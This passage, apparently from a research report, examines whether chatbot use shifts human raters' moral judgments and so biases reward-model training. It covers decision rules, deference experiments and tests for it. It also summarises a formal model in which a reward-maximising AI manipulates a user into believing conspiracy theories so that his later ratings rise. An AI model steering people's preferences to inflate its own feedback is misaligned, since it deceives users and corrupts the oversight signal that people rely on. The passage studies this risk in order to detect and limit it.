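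This calculation leaves out the group comparison because chance isn't the main source of error in that comparison. It also assumes that the survey forecast has no systematic error and that the trial's raters resemble the pool. The result also depends on the size of the claimed effect. If the developer had tested an effect of 1 point per heavy user instead of 3, the combined ratio would be only 3, and a starting probability of 20% would rise to 43%.

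### A decision rule written in advance

The developer can make two kinds of mistake. With a *false alarm*, it blames AI for a change that people made on their own and discards real moral learning. Its next model then reflects views that people have since given up, perhaps for good reasons. With a *missed effect*, it unknowingly trains the next model on judgments that earlier models influenced.

Suppose the developer judges a missed effect three times as costly as a false alarm, because a missed effect can feed on itself. Let *p* be the probability of an AI effect. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × 1, and doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × 3. Acting is cheaper when

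*p* > 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%

At a 73% probability of AI influence, the developer should act. Only a starting probability below about 3% would change that decision. If both mistakes were equally bad, the threshold for acting would be 50%. If discarding moral learning were three times as bad as training on AI influence, the threshold would be 75%, and the developer should not act because 73% falls just short.

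This differs from acting only on statistically significant results. The survey remainder isn't significant, but that doesn't make an AI effect improbable. A developer that waited for significance in every test would in practice treat a false alarm as far worse than a missed effect, without having decided that it was.

The developer should *pre-register* the rule, which means giving a dated copy to someone outside the company before anyone sees the results. The copy should state the two costs, the starting probability, the smallest effect that matters, the planned analyses and what happens if those analyses conflict. A developer whose raters' judgments have moved towards those of its own product has a motive to call the change moral progress, and after seeing the results it could easily choose costs that support that view.

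### Responses in proportion to the evidence

The 25% threshold belongs to one response with one set of costs. Cheap precautions need less evidence, and expensive measures need more. For each response, the threshold is

cost if AI had no effect / (cost if AI had no effect + loss avoided if it did)

The costs below are invented, in the same units as before.

| Response | Cost if AI had no effect | Loss avoided if it did | Worth doing above |
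|---|---|---|---|
| Log raters' AI use and save chatbots' answers to the anchor items | 0.05 | 0.95 | 5% |
| Hold some rating sessions without devices, and hide model suggestions until raters have answered | 0.3 | 1.7 | 15% |
| Give heavy users' new verdicts less weight where chatbots disagreed with the 2021 raters | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| Set the new ratings aside and collect others from low-exposure raters | 12 | 4 | 75% |

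A probability of 73% is high enough to justify every action except replacing the ratings. That decision is so close that it depends on the starting probability, so the developer should gather better evidence before paying for new ratings. Repeating the random offer with people who don't yet use AI would be a good way to do that.

Heavy users are younger on average, so giving them less weight would remove some young people's opinions from the training data along with the AI influence. The developer can largely avoid losing those opinions by lowering the weights of heavy users and raising those of light users within each age group.

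It could also train two reward models, one on all the ratings and one on ratings from low-exposure raters of similar ages, and compare which answers each model scores higher. If the two models almost always rank answers the same way, the AI effect may be real but make little practical difference.

### Convinced by reasons or deferring to a source

The decision rule so far treats AI influence as a harm, but whether it is one may depend on how the rater was influenced. A rater may accept white lies because a chatbot gave an argument that they considered and found sound, or only because the chatbot accepts them. Philosophers call the second *deference*, which means believing something because of who says it. Deferring to a physicist about physics is sensible, but many philosophers object to deferring on moral questions, because a person who defers may not understand the view they hold or develop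 their own judgment.

Landes, Francis and Everett (2026) studied which of these happens when people take moral advice from AI. Their paper, *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, reports three experiments with UK residents on Prolific, using everyday dilemmas. In one dilemma, a person has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that someone online would pay $300. Participants answered on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one.

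In the first study, 189 people read advice written by GPT-4o. The researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a human with a philosophy doctorate. People who read advice favoring the selfish option answered about 13 points closer to that option than people who read advice favoring the altruistic one. The supposed source made no detectable difference, even though participants rated the human as more reliable.

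The second study tested whether a chatbot's track record matters. Its 490 participants judged a dilemma, then asked a chatbot their own questions. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to give half of them useless advice. When one person asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended interpretive dance and potted plants. Everyone then read prewritten advice on the original dilemma, presented as the chatbot's, and judged the dilemma again. Selfish and altruistic advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart when the chatbot had been useful and 29 points apart when it had been useless. The difference between those two gaps could be due to chance.

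That result could mean that people had weighed the reasons for themselves, so the third study varied the reasons. All 663 participants received a recommendation to choose the selfish option. One group saw plausible reasons for it, another saw a neutral summary of the dilemma with no reasons, and a third saw absurd reasons, such as that an undervalued laptop might become sentient and feel unappreciated. The recommendation moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option when it came without reasons, and about 7 points the other way when the reasons were absurd. Plausible reasons did not have a significantly larger effect than no reasons.

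Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something about it looks clearly wrong. *Justification optional* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2026) likewise found that, among 1,269 people, advice was no more persuasive with reasons than without them, whether it was attributed to a chatbot or a human.

The third study doesn't rule out an effect of reasons. If the groups were about equal in size, the published averages imply a shift of roughly 10 points with plausible reasons and 7 without. The researchers planned the sample to detect a difference of about 9 points in the final answers, so they could easily have missed a 3-point difference. The summary in the no-reasons version also ended by mentioning the $300 offer, so participants could have worked out the reason themselves. The researchers also didn't follow participants over time, and views that people adopt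 through deference may fade sooner.

The finding gives the developer reason to be cautious about rating tools that display a model's verdict, because the verdict may influence raters almost as much without the model's arguments.

### Three tests

The developer can try to separate reasons from deference among its own raters. It should run these tests in device-free sessions.

New cases show whether a rater took in a reason or only a verdict. Suppose a chatbot defended a white lie about a gift by saying that nobody would act on it. A rater who accepts that reason should also excuse false praise for a colleague's farewell speech, but not for the business plan of a friend who is about to invest his savings in it. A rater who learned only that white lies are fine will excuse both. If heavy users have become more lenient about the speech but not the business plan, reasons probably played a part.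 If they have become equally lenient about both, they may have picked up only the verdict.

To test whether raters hold their new verdict for reasons, the developer can randomly give some of them a strong objection to it and others a weak one. Raters who hold the view for reasons should be more likely to reconsider after the strong objection. The developer can also test whether raters who moved towards a chatbot's verdict are relying on its authority. It tells a random half of them that a newer version gives the opposite answer, but only if this is true, and offers no argument for that answer. The other half simply judge the case again. Suppose 25% of the first group return to their old verdict, compared with 10% of the second. The 15-point difference suggests that some raters were relying on the chatbot's authority. With 200 raters in each group, the margin of error on this difference is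 about 7 points. The result isn't proof of deference, since a thoughtful person might also reconsider on learning that the chatbot's answers conflict.

Raters' own explanations are the easiest evidence to collect but the least trustworthy. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military cadets who received moral advice from a robot or a human, one cadet wrote, "I adjusted my answer to follow the SIEMA's request of minimizing death" (SIEMA was the study's term for the advisor). The cadet cited both the advisor's request and a moral reason, so this could be deference, agreement or some of each. In the third study by Landes and colleagues, people who had seen plausible reasons reported more rethinking than those who had seen none, although their answers hadn't moved significantly further.

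A rater's explanation is more useful when the developer checks it against new cases. If a rater writes that a lie is harmless when nobody relies on it, their verdict should change in a case where somebody does.

### Which influence is legitimate?

People who agree on the measurements can still disagree about whether AI's influence on raters was acceptable. Some ethicists welcome artificial moral advisors because a chatbot might point out a bias or ask a question that nobody else would. Critics reply that a better verdict matters little if the person has stopped thinking. Others look at how the change happened. A rater who chose to argue with a chatbot and could stop at any time has more control over the result than one whose rating tool filled in an answer before they gave their own.

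*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models the problem formally. In one example, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate this at −100 now, but once he believed the theories he would rate it at +100 each time. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him, because the gains exceed the initial loss from the third step on. Bob's judgments before and after the change conflict, and the model has no neutral version of him to decide between them. The numbers could be the same for a man who learns to question prejudices he grew up with, but most people would approve of that influence.

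The paper compares eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve and finds problems with all of them. Four of the eight ways correspond to choices the developer in the example could make.

| Whose judgment counts | Acceptance rate to train towards | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The raters in 2021 | 40% | Fixes the model to old views, even if people had good reasons to change |
| The raters in 2026 | 45% | Accepts any influence, including manipulation |
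| The raters in 2026 as they would have been without AI | 41% to 43.2% | Rejects improvements that AI helped people to make |
| All versions of the raters, each with a veto | Only changes that every version prefers to having no AI | May permit almost nothing |

Carroll and colleagues compare standard chatbot training on human feedback to the approach in the second row, because people judge answers after the model has had a chance to influence them. They designed the fourth approach and acknowledge that it is often too cautious, since doing nothing may be the only option that no version of the person objects to.

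The third row uses the counterfactual that the developer has been trying to estimate. Carroll and colleagues likewise define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system. This works as a definition, but it has several problems as a moral standard. Without AI, the raters could still have been swayed by advertising, party loyalty and bad advice from friends, so their views would not necessarily have been better. Some raters may also have changed a verdict because a chatbot corrected a factual mistake, and the developer would have little reason to undo that correction.

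A rater may also have had no settled view before AI exposure, and so none to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that when people are asked for their preferences, they often construct them on the spot from cues in the context, particularly on questions of value. If a rater had no opinion about a case before being asked to rate it, AI may have changed the cues without replacing an earlier conviction.

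How much the distinction matters depends on what the developer wants from its raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates three roles that raters can play in training on human feedback: extending the designers' own judgments, providing independent evidence, or acting as an authority. If raters extend the designers' judgments, a change caused by AI is a fault only when it moves them away from the designers' standard. If they act as an authority, the developer has to ask whether the new view is really theirs, and there is a strong case that it is if they reached it by weighing reasons.

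Even a well-reasoned change in raters' moral judgments creates a problem if the developer uses those judgments as evidence about the model. If a chatbot convinces 500 raters with one good argument, their new verdicts may be sincere and correct, but they are not 500 independent confirmations that the chatbot is right. The developer can respect the change without counting those verdicts as independent support for the model.

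### What AI developers have published

A general search found no AI developer that had published a programme in 2025 or 2026 for checking whether AI exposure changes its raters' moral judgments. This is weak evidence that no such programme exists, because the search didn't cover OpenAI, Google or Meta individually and companies may do this work without publishing it.

The closest published work is about users rather than raters. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot service, partly to find ones in which people handed moral judgments over to the model. Severe cases of the problems it studied occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were more common in personal areas such as relationships. According to Anthropic, the conversations came from one week in December 2025, and the most common severe problem was a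 risk of distorted beliefs about reality, in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, followed by a risk of distorted value judgments.

The study rates conversations and doesn't measure whether the person judged differently afterwards. A developer could still apply the method to its raters' conversations to find raters who regularly ask for moral verdicts, and then give them anchor items. In another Anthropic study, Huang, Durmus and colleagues identified 3,307 values that Claude 3 and 3.5 models expressed in real conversations, which could help a developer decide where to look for a model's influence.

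Outside the companies, *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes an audit for a related problem. It argues that long periods of stressful or distressing work may shift raters' preferences, so that training data partly records the raters' condition. The proposal doesn't address AI exposure, but the effects of exposure and distress could be hard to tell apart, because raters who spend their days provoking harmful answers from a chatbot may experience a lot of both. A developer that monitors either should therefore record both.
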